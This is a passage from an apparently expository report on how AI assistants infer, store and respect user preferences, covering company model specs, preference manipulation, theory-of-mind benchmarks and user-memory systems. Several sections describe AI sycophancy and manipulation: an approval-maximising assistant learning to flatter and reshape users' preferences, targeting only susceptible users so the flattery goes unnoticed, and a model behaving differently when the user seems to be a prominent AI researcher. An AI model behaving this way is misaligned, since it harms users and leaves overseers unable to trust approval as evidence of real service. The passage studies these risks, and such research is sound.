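Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, a test close to considered preference. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

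OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction, its context and the user's history. By default, they should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. They must not pursue goals beyond those the instructions state or logically imply. For example, a model can advise a user about a difficult situation with a peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative.

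Models should also assume that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should briefly mention this and then respect the user's decision. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is sick of their job plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The model has a record that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income. In the approved reply, the model mentions these goals before drafting anything. Just supplying the letter counts as a violation.

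This example shows how hard it is to identify a considered preference. OpenAI treats the older goal as the deeper one, but the user may have thought about leaving for months and stopped caring about the house. Mentioning the savings once is probably harmless, but if the assistant withheld the letter until the user justified themselves, it would be putting an old memory ahead of their current judgement.

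Both companies tell their models to avoid sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them. Under OpenAI's rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and feedback on a user's work should be constructive. For instance, praising a user's haiku without mentioning that it doesn't follow the 5-7-5 syllable pattern breaks the rule.

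OpenAI gives this rule "user" authority, so a user can override it only explicitly. Users can override weaker rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines, implicitly, through hints such as their history. The assistant therefore shouldn't flatter the novelist because of their thumbs-up clicks, but it could if the novelist told it to "only say nice things today". The rule about raising long-term goals is only a guideline, so a user who always dismisses such reminders could implicitly turn them off.

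OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI announced no change to the rules described here, though both updates also include small edits that it doesn't list. These documents are evidence of how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way.

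### Why a user's agreement may not be enough

Both sets of rules assume that an assistant can check a request against something deeper that the user wants. The main objection to relying on users' preferences is that the assistant may have helped to create them:

1. Some preferences form while a person is using the system.
2. A system rewarded for approval can gain approval by changing those preferences.
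3. A better model of the user makes this easier.
4. So a user's agreement cannot by itself show that the system served them.

There is good evidence that some preferences form during an interaction. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of it from psychology and economics. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the odds are the same. Their preferences also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. A traveller with no opinion about two Lisbon neighbourhoods might therefore pick one because the assistant listed it first, then come to prefer it because they picked it.

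Other preferences are more stable. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain to begin with, and broad values such as security and achievement persist for a long time. The objection therefore applies more to a novelist who has never worked with an editor than to a traveller who has avoided overnight flights for twenty years. It can hold even if some preferences don't change, and an assistant is probably most useful in unfamiliar situations, where people's preferences are weakest.

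### How approval can reward changing the user

Carroll and others (2024), whose work Kanwal and Tran describe, treat a user's preferences as part of the situation that a system's actions can change. A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the novelist rates each reply from 0 to 10. At first they give blunt criticism 6, no comment 5 and flattery 3. After two flattering replies they get used to flattery, and from then on they give it 9, no comment 5 and blunt criticism 3. The other two policies leave their preferences unchanged. Over ten chapters, the totals are:

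| What the assistant does | Ratings it actually receives | Total by the original preferences | Total by the changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Flattery | 78 | 30 | 90 |
| No comment | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An assistant that maximises ratings will flatter the novelist, although flattery is the worst policy by the novelist's original preferences. By the end, the novelist would sincerely say they prefer flattery. We can't tell from the ratings whether flattery served them, because that depends on whether their original or changed preferences should count.

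Carroll and others found that existing training methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at one time over those at another. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences visible in a person's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, favours the preferences they have after the interaction. Recommenders usually favour whatever engages people at the moment.

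Carroll and others also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every version of the user's preferences. In the example, this rules out both flattery and criticism, so the novelist gets no comments. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably often lead to inaction in real cases too.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o is a real example of approval rewarding flattery. The Verge reported that OpenAI withdrew the update because it made ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models' behaviour, and it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case supports only part of the objection, because it doesn't show that the update changed anyone's preferences. People who already liked praise could have given the same ratings.

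Much of Kanwal and Tran's evidence that software can change people at scale comes from social media. In a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The second result shows how revealed preference can differ from interest, because these people had chosen to use Facebook but felt better without it. Still, moods and political opinions are not quite preferences, and neither group of researchers tested whether a system would learn to change people in order to win their approval.

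### Why a better user model cuts both ways

Better theory of mind may help AI systems cooperate with people, as Ward points out, but may also help them deceive and manipulate people. An assistant that flattered everyone would annoy writers who firmly want criticism, and their low ratings would discourage the flattery. With a good user model, it could flatter only the writers who are likely to come to enjoy it, and be candid with the rest. This would earn it more approval overall, and the manipulation would be harder to detect because most users would see an honest assistant.

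This argument is about what could happen and doesn't measure how often it does. An assistant with no user model would be worse at manipulating people, but it would also be worse at helping them, because it couldn't recognise that the novelist's thumbs-down might mean only that the criticism stung.

OpenAI's rule about phrasing suggests a test for assistants that remember their users. A tester could ask the same factual question with and without the user's opinions in the assistant's memory. If the facts in the answer changed to match those opinions, that would be a sign of sycophancy. The test wouldn't detect an assistant that gave accurate facts but gradually changed what the user wanted.

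### Influence by reasons and by manipulation

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and that such influence is natural and not bad in itself. They are right that it is unavoidable, since an assistant has to list flights in some order and describe them in some way. But their argument only counts against banning influence. If even a well-designed assistant shapes what its users want, their approval is weaker evidence that it served them.

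Distinguishing between kinds of influence helps more. Chen and colleagues follow Sax, who says that manipulation works by infiltrating a person's decision-making instead of engaging with them straightforwardly. If the assistant tells the user with the suitcase that the cheapest fare no longer includes one, they may switch to another fare for a reason they can check. A false warning that only one seat is left may also change their choice, but by giving them a false belief.

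Accurate information can change preferences too. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those beliefs changes their preferences. A rule against changing any preferences would also prohibit this kind of help.

An assistant can also steer a user without saying anything false, for example by mentioning that the cheap flight is often late but not that the expensive one is too. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as forms of steering, and forbids models to use them to pursue their own agenda. One practical test is whether the user would still be influenced if they knew how the influence worked. A traveller who learns why the assistant mentioned the suitcase rule still has a reason to change fares, but might reconsider after learning that it left out the expensive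 flight's delays. The test isn't perfect, because the order or wording of options may affect people even when they know it can.

The objection therefore holds only with the qualifier "by itself". A user's agreement is better evidence if they had the preference before they used the assistant, or if their preference changed because they learned something true.

### Constructive Alignment

Instead of asking only whether a system satisfies a user's preferences, Kanwal and Tran propose asking how it affects them over time. They call this approach Constructive Alignment. Their model tracks the state of the world (x), the user's preferences (θ) and the user's beliefs (b), which change together from one step to the next:

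(x, θ, b at the next step) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

The symbol ~ here means that the right-hand side gives the probability of each possible next state. The AI's action is a, and m is how the system presents information and asks for input. In a flight search, a might be which flights to offer, and m might be showing prices before durations. Kanwal and Tran separate them because the AI's learned policy determines a, while designers and institutions determine m. Separating them makes it easier to tell which one caused a change in the user.

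They divide preferences into four layers, which can conflict: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The novelist might enjoy praise, want to fix the dialogue, think of themselves as a serious writer and value achievement. The system should improve the user's well-being within five limits, which Kanwal and Tran call "meta-preferences":

- **Inner coherence:** The system shouldn't cause too much conflict between the layers. For example, someone may work longer hours to support their family and end up undermining that commitment.
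- **Reflective endorsement:** Looking back, the user shouldn't wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** The user's preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the user's preferences.
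- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the system is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The flattery example shows why one limit isn't enough. Reflective endorsement alone would allow the flattery, because it judges the outcome by the user's final preferences, and by then the novelist likes being flattered. Bounded influence could catch it. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the user's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, and add it up over time:

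sum over all steps of Δ(t) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the gap at step t and B is the total influence allowed. At first the novelist rates flattery 3 points below criticism, and after two chapters they rate it 6 points above, a shift of 9. If their preferences would have stayed the same under the baseline, that gap lasts for eight chapters and uses up 72 points of B. Kanwal and Tran also cap Δ(t) at each step to limit how fast preferences change. As written, though, the cap limits the size of the gap at any moment rather than how fast it grows.

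The sum also counts good influence. Suppose an assistant uses accurate explanations to convince the novelist that criticism is worth having, and the novelist wants it from then on. That change would use up the allowance in every later chapter, just as the flattery did. The formula treats the two cases differently only if the baseline does. For example, if the baseline is a good human editor who would have convinced the novelist anyway, there is no gap to count.

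Much therefore depends on the baseline, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify what it should be, how to measure the gap, or how large the allowance should be. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The system also has to infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour, feedback and language, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies.

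Constructive Alignment is so far a proposal about what to measure, and no experiment has shown that the limits work. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. By that standard, an assistant that remembers its user for years needs more checks than a search box someone uses once.

### Conversation as the main source of preferences

Chen and colleagues propose that direct conversation should be a system's "primary and ultimate source" of information about a user's preferences and values. They focus on agents that help people exercise more or eat better. Past behaviour is a particularly bad guide for these agents, because it consists of the habits the user wants to change.

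In their example, John tells his exercise agent that he doesn't like his schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he hasn't, but wants more variety. He asks it to add swimming and make its suggestions more random. With only a record of skipped workouts, the agent could easily have concluded that John no longer wanted to exercise.

Chen and colleagues call such a conversation an "alignment dialogue". Either the user or the agent can start it. For example, the agent might start one when it detects that the user has ignored its advice. The two first discuss the support itself, such as whether to move a workout. If that isn't enough, the agent asks about the user's values and may update its user model. The dialogue can help whether the agent misunderstood the user from the start or something has changed since, such as the weather or the user's stress or goals.

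Chen and colleagues ran two online focus groups with 13 adults (average age 26) to find out how people would want these conversations to go. The participants read six scenarios with scripted dialogues and discussed them. Some of their comments conflicted. One participant wanted John to be able to say that he wasn't working out that day, so that the app would stop bothering him. Another complained that an agent wasn't helping him to be healthier if it didn't argue with him. One liked a dialogue because the agent tried to understand their reasoning, while another couldn't see why the agent asked whether convenience was important.

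The participants didn't use a working agent, so their comments can't show whether such dialogues improve a user model or help anyone exercise. They only described how they would like to tell an agent their preferences, and people might react differently to an agent that questioned them every week.

Conversation can also influence users. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking about a preference can help to form it. Users may also check an assistant's work less carefully after it has asked them questions. Chen and colleagues let the agent try to convince users to stick to the behaviour they said they wanted. They deliberately leave open whether the agent should support what a user wants now or what the user needs in the long term, and focus on how the user and the agent can discuss it.

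The assistant could point out to the novelist that they asked for blunt criticism but gave its bluntest replies low ratings, and ask whether to follow the request or the ratings. The novelist might answer that they want encouragement until the draft is finished and criticism after that. Their request and ratings didn't show this preference, and they may not have had it until the assistant asked.

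## How well language models infer mental states and use what they infer

A language model doesn't explicitly calculate the probabilities in the food-truck and flight examples. Researchers therefore have to test what it infers about a person and, separately, whether the inference affects what it does next. Many models have done well on tests of inference but badly on tests of whether they use what they infer.

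### One story and three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a benchmark around this difference. In one of its stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No, because she can't see inside the can.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
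- **Judgment:** She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes, given what she knew.)

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind. The other two test applied theory of mind, because the model has to take Mary's ignorance into account without a cue. The benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories set in places such as shops, hospitals and offices. No story states that the person is unaware, so the model has to infer it.

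The user who thinks the cheapest fare still includes a suitcase is in Mary's position. An assistant might correctly answer that this user hasn't heard about the change, but still infer from their choice of that fare that they travel light.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a very large gap of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgment questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so these errors are systematic. The model usually predicted that people would act on information they didn't have. Its average across the three types of question was 51.5%, which is close to chance and hides the difference between the scores.

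Saxena and colleagues then tried a reminder that Gu and colleagues had introduced. They asked the model the awareness question first and included its answer in the prompt for the next question. This raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. The answer came from the model itself, so at least some of the original errors happened because the model didn't use something it could already infer. But the reminder is also a hint that awareness matters, and users' requests usually don't include such a hint.

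The judgment score improved much less, from 26.2% to 34.0%. When Saxena and colleagues instead showed the model an answered behaviour question from a related story, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% but its judgment score fell to 14.0%. A model that had learned to reason from Mary's beliefs should have improved on both.

### Larger and newer models

Saxena and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the gap persists in frontier models. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including several that were at the frontier when they came out:

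| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The gap therefore appears in larger models too. The gap didn't shrink steadily with newer models, since o1-preview did better on both applied questions than the later o1 and GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in 2025, and we can't tell from these scores how the models of late 2026 would do.

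The last four models in the table are reasoning models, which their developers trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. That helps only if the steps include the person's beliefs. Gu and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, after telling it to think step by step. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control, but its steps didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake. Setting o1 to reason for longer raised its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

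Reminders helped some larger models a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped either model. An assistant may therefore benefit more from answering a specific question before acting, such as whether the user knows that the fare has changed.

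### The dispute over what the tests show

SimpleToM's scores are harder to interpret because the correct answers to its awareness and judgment questions never vary. The person in every story is unaware, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and the person's action is always reasonable. A model that tended to answer "no" would score high on awareness without inferring anything, and one that tended to call the action unreasonable whenever a story mentioned something bad would score very low on judgment. Such tendencies could partly explain why GPT-oss-20B, another model that Saxena and colleagues tested, scored 100% on awareness and 3.1% on judgment.

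The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. For the same Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues reported 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. Both sets of results have a large gap between awareness and behaviour, but their judgment scores differ by 28 points.

BigToM, an older benchmark, checks for fixed answering habits by giving each story two versions, one in which the character sees the important event and one in which they don't. A model earns credit only if it gets both right. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.5% on belief questions and 39.5% on action questions under this rule. The model did better on actions than on beliefs, the reverse of what Saxena and colleagues found, and these results make its near-perfect awareness score look much less impressive.

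GPT-5-mini scored 93.5% on beliefs and 88.0% on actions, so a newer model can do well on both. BigToM is probably easier in one respect, because its stories often explicitly describe what a character sees or fails to notice, while in SimpleToM the model has to infer that perception matters. The size of the gap between belief and action scores seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

An earlier form of this dispute began when Michal Kosinski reported that language models did well on false-belief stories. Tomer Ullman then altered such stories in ways that seem trivial to people, and GPT-3 failed on the altered versions. He concluded that the model hadn't grasped the principle behind the stories.

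de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated this kind of test with reasoning models. They wrote new stories, because newer models might have seen Ullman's in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning mode off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box.

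On ten of the fourteen altered items, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off. Almost every model failed the other four. In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong, presumably because the flower is now on top of the suitcase, where Adu will see it. They suggest that a model would need to picture the scene to notice the difference.

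They conclude that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's correction about the shoe box fits this conclusion. The flower story supports Ullman more, because the model seems to have matched it to a familiar type of puzzle and given that puzzle's usual answer. The test has only fourteen altered items, too few to settle the question.

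### Stating a belief and adapting to someone

Users react to what an assistant does, and the assistant has to adapt in turn. Story tests don't measure this ability, because a story stays the same whatever the model answers. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) argue in *Beyond Successful Play* that success on fixed questions doesn't show that a model can adapt. They also argue that successful adaptation doesn't show that a model tracks beliefs, because the model could be exploiting a pattern in the other player's actions.

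To separate these abilities, Xie and colleagues had models play repeated rounds of hide-and-seek against simple programs. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins one if they differ. Some programs keep a running estimate of what the model will do next. The researchers recorded these estimates so they could compare them with what the model reported about its opponent's beliefs, which nobody can do with a human user.

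Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on past games improved its play against a familiar opponent. But the trained model's reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than always guessing 50%.

GPT-5.4, which is newer than the models in the SimpleToM table, had a similar weakness. When it had to infer an opponent's beliefs from the game's history, its reports were also less accurate than the constant guess. Asking it to state those beliefs along with its prediction didn't clearly improve the prediction. But when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's actual beliefs, it made the best available choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. That comparison covers only 54 decisions in each condition, and the game is far simpler than a conversation.

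This result is compatible with SimpleToM, where models inferred beliefs easily but failed to use them, because the tests differ in how hard the beliefs are to infer. Working out that Mary can't see inside a can takes only common sense, while an opponent's changing expectations are hard to recover from a list of moves. In both tests, models did much better when the relevant belief was already in the prompt. An assistant might therefore do quite well if it could first make an accurate note of what its user believes.

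A model may answer questions about people's mental states poorly even when it is given correct notes on them. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a benchmark about people whose mental states change over five scenes. They gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, compared with about 14% for guessing. An assistant that helps a user over months would need to reason about changes like these.

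### Inferring preferences over five rounds

Preferences are easier to test than beliefs because they show up in choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses the flight task mentioned earlier to test whether language models learn a user's preferences from what the user picks. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, and a simulated user then reveals which one they prefer. Each of the 624 simulated users has a different set of preferences about the flights' four features. After every round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it whether its answers are right.

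Guessing would be right a third of the time. An exact calculation with Bayes' rule was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45% to 51%. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%, so the task is hard for humans too. Neither telling the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. All these models are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

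Qiu and colleagues also had the simulated user ask the model questions such as how much, on a scale from 1 to 5, the user cared about price. They then used a simple formula to choose flights based on the model's answers. This generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation, so with preferences too, models seem better at stating what they infer than at using it.

The researchers then trained three small models further, in two ways. In "oracle teaching", the models learned from example conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", the assistant in the examples made the recommendations of the exact calculation, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The wrong guesses turned out to be the better lesson. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores in the final round:

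| Task | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The first round suggests why. The user hasn't chosen anything yet, so an assistant that recommends the right flight must be using information from outside the conversation. A model that imitates this assistant learns little about how to use the evidence it does have. The Bayesian assistant always makes the best guess the evidence allows, even when that guess is wrong.

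The gains on hotels and shopping are more surprising, because the models trained only on flights. The shopping task used descriptions of real products, with preferences such as "machine washable" that are hard to fit into an exact calculation. Training on a simple task with a computable right answer may therefore help with messier tasks that lack one.

The results with real people were less clear. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights in five rounds. The trained models again improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching still beat oracle teaching. But the untrained models also did well from early on, apparently because they predicted that people prefer cheap flights, as most do. With some types of model, Bayesian teaching gave no advantage over this prediction.

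Every system also did much worse with real people than with simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted the preferences they had just stated. The models trained with Bayesian teaching did better than the exact calculation they had learned from. In that calculation, a set of preferences either fits a choice or doesn't, which is like assuming a very high β in the Boltzmann model, so it handles wrong clicks poorly. The language models had learned a rougher version of the method that tolerated such errors better.

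### Whether the trained models have Bayesian beliefs

A model could learn to make the same recommendations as the Bayesian assistant without representing anything like a probability distribution over what the user wants. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* reports a test of this on the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B. It sets four requirements, each stricter than the last:

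1. **The model acts like a Bayesian.** After Bayesian teaching, the model's recommendations agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% after oracle teaching. When it disagreed, it usually leaned towards the calculation's second choice, as a Bayesian with slightly wrong beliefs would.
2. **Its activations encode the right beliefs.** The researchers trained probes, which are simple programs that read information from a network's internal activations. From the middle layers, the probes could recover roughly what the exact calculation believed about the user. They did this more accurately after Bayesian teaching.
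3. **The model uses those beliefs.** The researchers blended in activations from conversations with users who had, for example, a strong preference for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77% on this test. The one with oracle teaching scored 52%, close to chance.
4. **It turns beliefs into choices correctly.** The researchers took the beliefs that the probes had recovered and put them into the Bayesian formula for choosing a flight. For the model with Bayesian teaching, the formula's choices were hardly better than the model's own (86% against 84%). For the model with oracle teaching, they were clearly better (78% against 69%).

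The model trained with Bayesian teaching met the first two requirements and partly met the others. The researchers conclude that it uses its beliefs roughly as well as it can, and that most of its remaining errors come from inaccurate beliefs. The model trained with oracle teaching encoded more about the user than it used in its recommendations. SimpleToM found a similar gap, but there the unused information was in an answer rather than in the activations.

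The third test worked only when the researchers changed the activations across eight layers and more than thirty positions in the text. Changing a single position had no effect. So the language model has a user model of a sort, but nobody could correct it by changing it in one place. All this evidence comes from a single task with only four features, and other tasks might give different results.

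### Training on simulated users

Preferences among flights are a small part of what an assistant needs to infer. Wang and colleagues tried to teach models about a wider range of mental states, such as goals, moods and worries. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for this because they rarely record what the user was thinking. Their method, Mind2Dialogue, gets around the problem by inventing the user:

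1. A language model receives a character description and writes down the character's current state of mind, including unresolved goals, mood and trust in the assistant.
2. It writes the character's next message, which reveals only part of that state.
3. A second role, the teacher, reads both the message and the hidden state and writes a helpful reply.
4. The first role updates the state in response to the reply, and the conversation continues.
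5. A smaller model, the student, learns to produce the teacher's replies from the conversation alone.

Wang and colleagues trained three student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,244 examples. About 40% were replies from these conversations, and the rest were questions and answers about the simulated users. They then tested the student models on personalisation benchmarks. PrefEval tests whether a model respects a preference the user expressed earlier, directly or indirectly. The first version of PersonaMem tests how well a model remembers users whose profiles change, and the second focuses on preferences that users only imply.

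| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, writing a reply | 23.4% | 56.8% | 21.1% | 90.8% |
| PrefEval, classification | 62.0% | 78.9% | 84.6% | 99.3% |
| PersonaMem-v1, multiple choice | 49.9% | 56.4% | 48.6% | 61.5% |
| PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice | 32.0% | 42.0% | 37.3% | 49.2% |

GPT-4o-mini could usually recognise a suitable answer on PrefEval but rarely wrote one. GPT-5-mini shows almost no such gap, even without training on simulated users. Implied preferences are still difficult, and GPT-5-mini chose the correct answer on PersonaMem-v2 only about half the time. The trained student model improved on every measure but stayed below GPT-5-mini on all of them, so it is unknown whether the method would help stronger models.

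An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that recognising preferences and using them are separate skills that a model has to learn. Training the model only on questions about users raised its PersonaMem-v2 multiple-choice score from 23.9% to 38.6%, but its PrefEval score for writing replies fell slightly, from 24.5% to 22.7%. Training it only on conversations raised the PrefEval score to 66.0% but hardly changed the PersonaMem-v2 score. Training on both kinds of example produced most of both gains.

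The training included no questions from BigToM, so that benchmark shows whether the students had learned something more general about beliefs. Llama's score rose from 18.5% to 43.3% on belief questions and from 39.5% to 57.3% on action questions. Qwen improved less. The third student, OLMo-3-7B, lost 8.2 points on beliefs and 7.0 on actions, although its PrefEval score for writing replies that follow users' preferences had risen by 26.6 points.

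These benchmarks don't show whether the students would serve real users better. Wang and colleagues describe the simulated states as settings that control the simulation, not measurements of anyone's mind. People checked 1,240 of the conversations and judged 98% coherent and consistent with the character, but consistent characters may still differ from real users.

Qiu and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about Mind2Dialogue, whose teacher can see the user's hidden state. In their experiment, students trained by a teacher that knew what the user wanted did worse than students trained by one that had to infer it from the conversation. Suppose the hidden state records that the user has a large suitcase, but the user asks only for the cheapest fare. The teacher will recommend a fare that includes luggage, and a student that sees only the request may learn to assume that users have suitcases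 instead of asking.

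## How an assistant stores a model of its user and lets the user correct it

If an assistant wrongly assumes that a user travels with a suitcase, the user can correct it in one sentence. Whether the assistant repeats the mistake on the next trip depends on where it stores its model of the user. It can store the model in the current conversation, in a written memory that lasts between conversations, or in the network's internal activations.

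| Place | What the user can see | What the user can change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The messages, but not always the text that the software adds to them | Anything, by saying so | Until the conversation ends |
| Written memory | Usually a list or summary, which may be incomplete | Entries, by editing or deleting them | Until the user or the system changes it |
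| Internal activations | Nothing, without special tools | Nothing directly, without special tools | The network computes them afresh as it reads |

The software copies parts of the written memory into the conversation, and the network computes its activations from the conversation's text, so editing a profile should change the activations too. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports three such edits, each of which shifted the model's activations smoothly in a consistent direction. But the activations grouped users more by how their profiles were worded than by their tastes. A probe used to predict each user's favourite genre from the activations was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common genre would have been right 53.0% of the time.

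### Notes within one conversation

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) describes a program that tracks what people know and believe in theory-of-mind tests. For each event in a story, the program records what changed in the world, what each person could observe, what they now believe and what they will do. Its rules allow a person's belief to change only if that person saw the change or heard about it. In the suitcase example, the program would update its record of the fare but not its record of the user's belief.

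On five benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when it answered directly and 77.7% when prompted to keep such notes itself. It averaged about 95.6% when the program kept them. The stories in these benchmarks usually make clear who saw what, but an assistant rarely knows whether its user has read the airline's email.

The conversation can also contain information about the user that the user didn't type. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds the email address of the user's account to the text the model reads. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether such information affects Claude by giving it the names, addresses and job details of 280 people. When the user seemed to be a well-known figure in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's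 character, the drop was 5.0 points.

The average effect is small, but users would find it hard to notice or correct. Summaries of Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of trials.

### ToM-SWE and its second agent

Programmers often leave out preferences that they have already expressed in earlier sessions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, gave the job of remembering them to a second agent, which works alongside the one that writes the code:

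1. The coding agent receives a request such as "implement a web scraper", which doesn't say which software library the developer prefers. It sends a question and the session so far to the second agent.
2. The second agent already has an overall profile of the developer in front of it. It can also search its summaries of past sessions, or the full records of those sessions.
3. It replies with suggestions, such as which library to use, and the coding agent takes them into account.
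4. After the session, the second agent stores the full record, summarises what the developer wanted and how they worked, and updates the overall profile.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 programming problems. They replaced each problem's description with a vague request from a simulated developer, played by GPT-5. The 15 simulated developers were based on 453 real coding sessions, and each had 20 past sessions that the agent could learn from. Some would answer only one question and might refuse to answer at all if the agent asked too many.

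With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, while the same platform, OpenHands, solved 18.1% without the second agent. These figures come from the paper's results section, but its introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%. On another benchmark with vague requests but no past sessions, the gap was smaller, at 63.4% against 51.9%. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the developer's history, although the simulated users also differed between the benchmarks.

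Access to the history wasn't enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues also tried letting the coding agent search past sessions directly, without a second agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the coding agent, the share of problems solved fell from 18.7% to 14.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, simulated users' satisfaction rose from 2.57 to 3.09 out of 5, but the second agent raised it to 3.62.

The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet isn't quite fair, because the second agent ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4. A preliminary run is a better test of whether two agents are necessary. In it, a single agent using Claude Sonnet 4 did both jobs and solved 27.2% of 100 problems. The model behind the second agent also matters. With the small model GPT-5 nano in that role, the system solved 38.0% of a sample of 100 problems, at an extra cost of about two cents per session.

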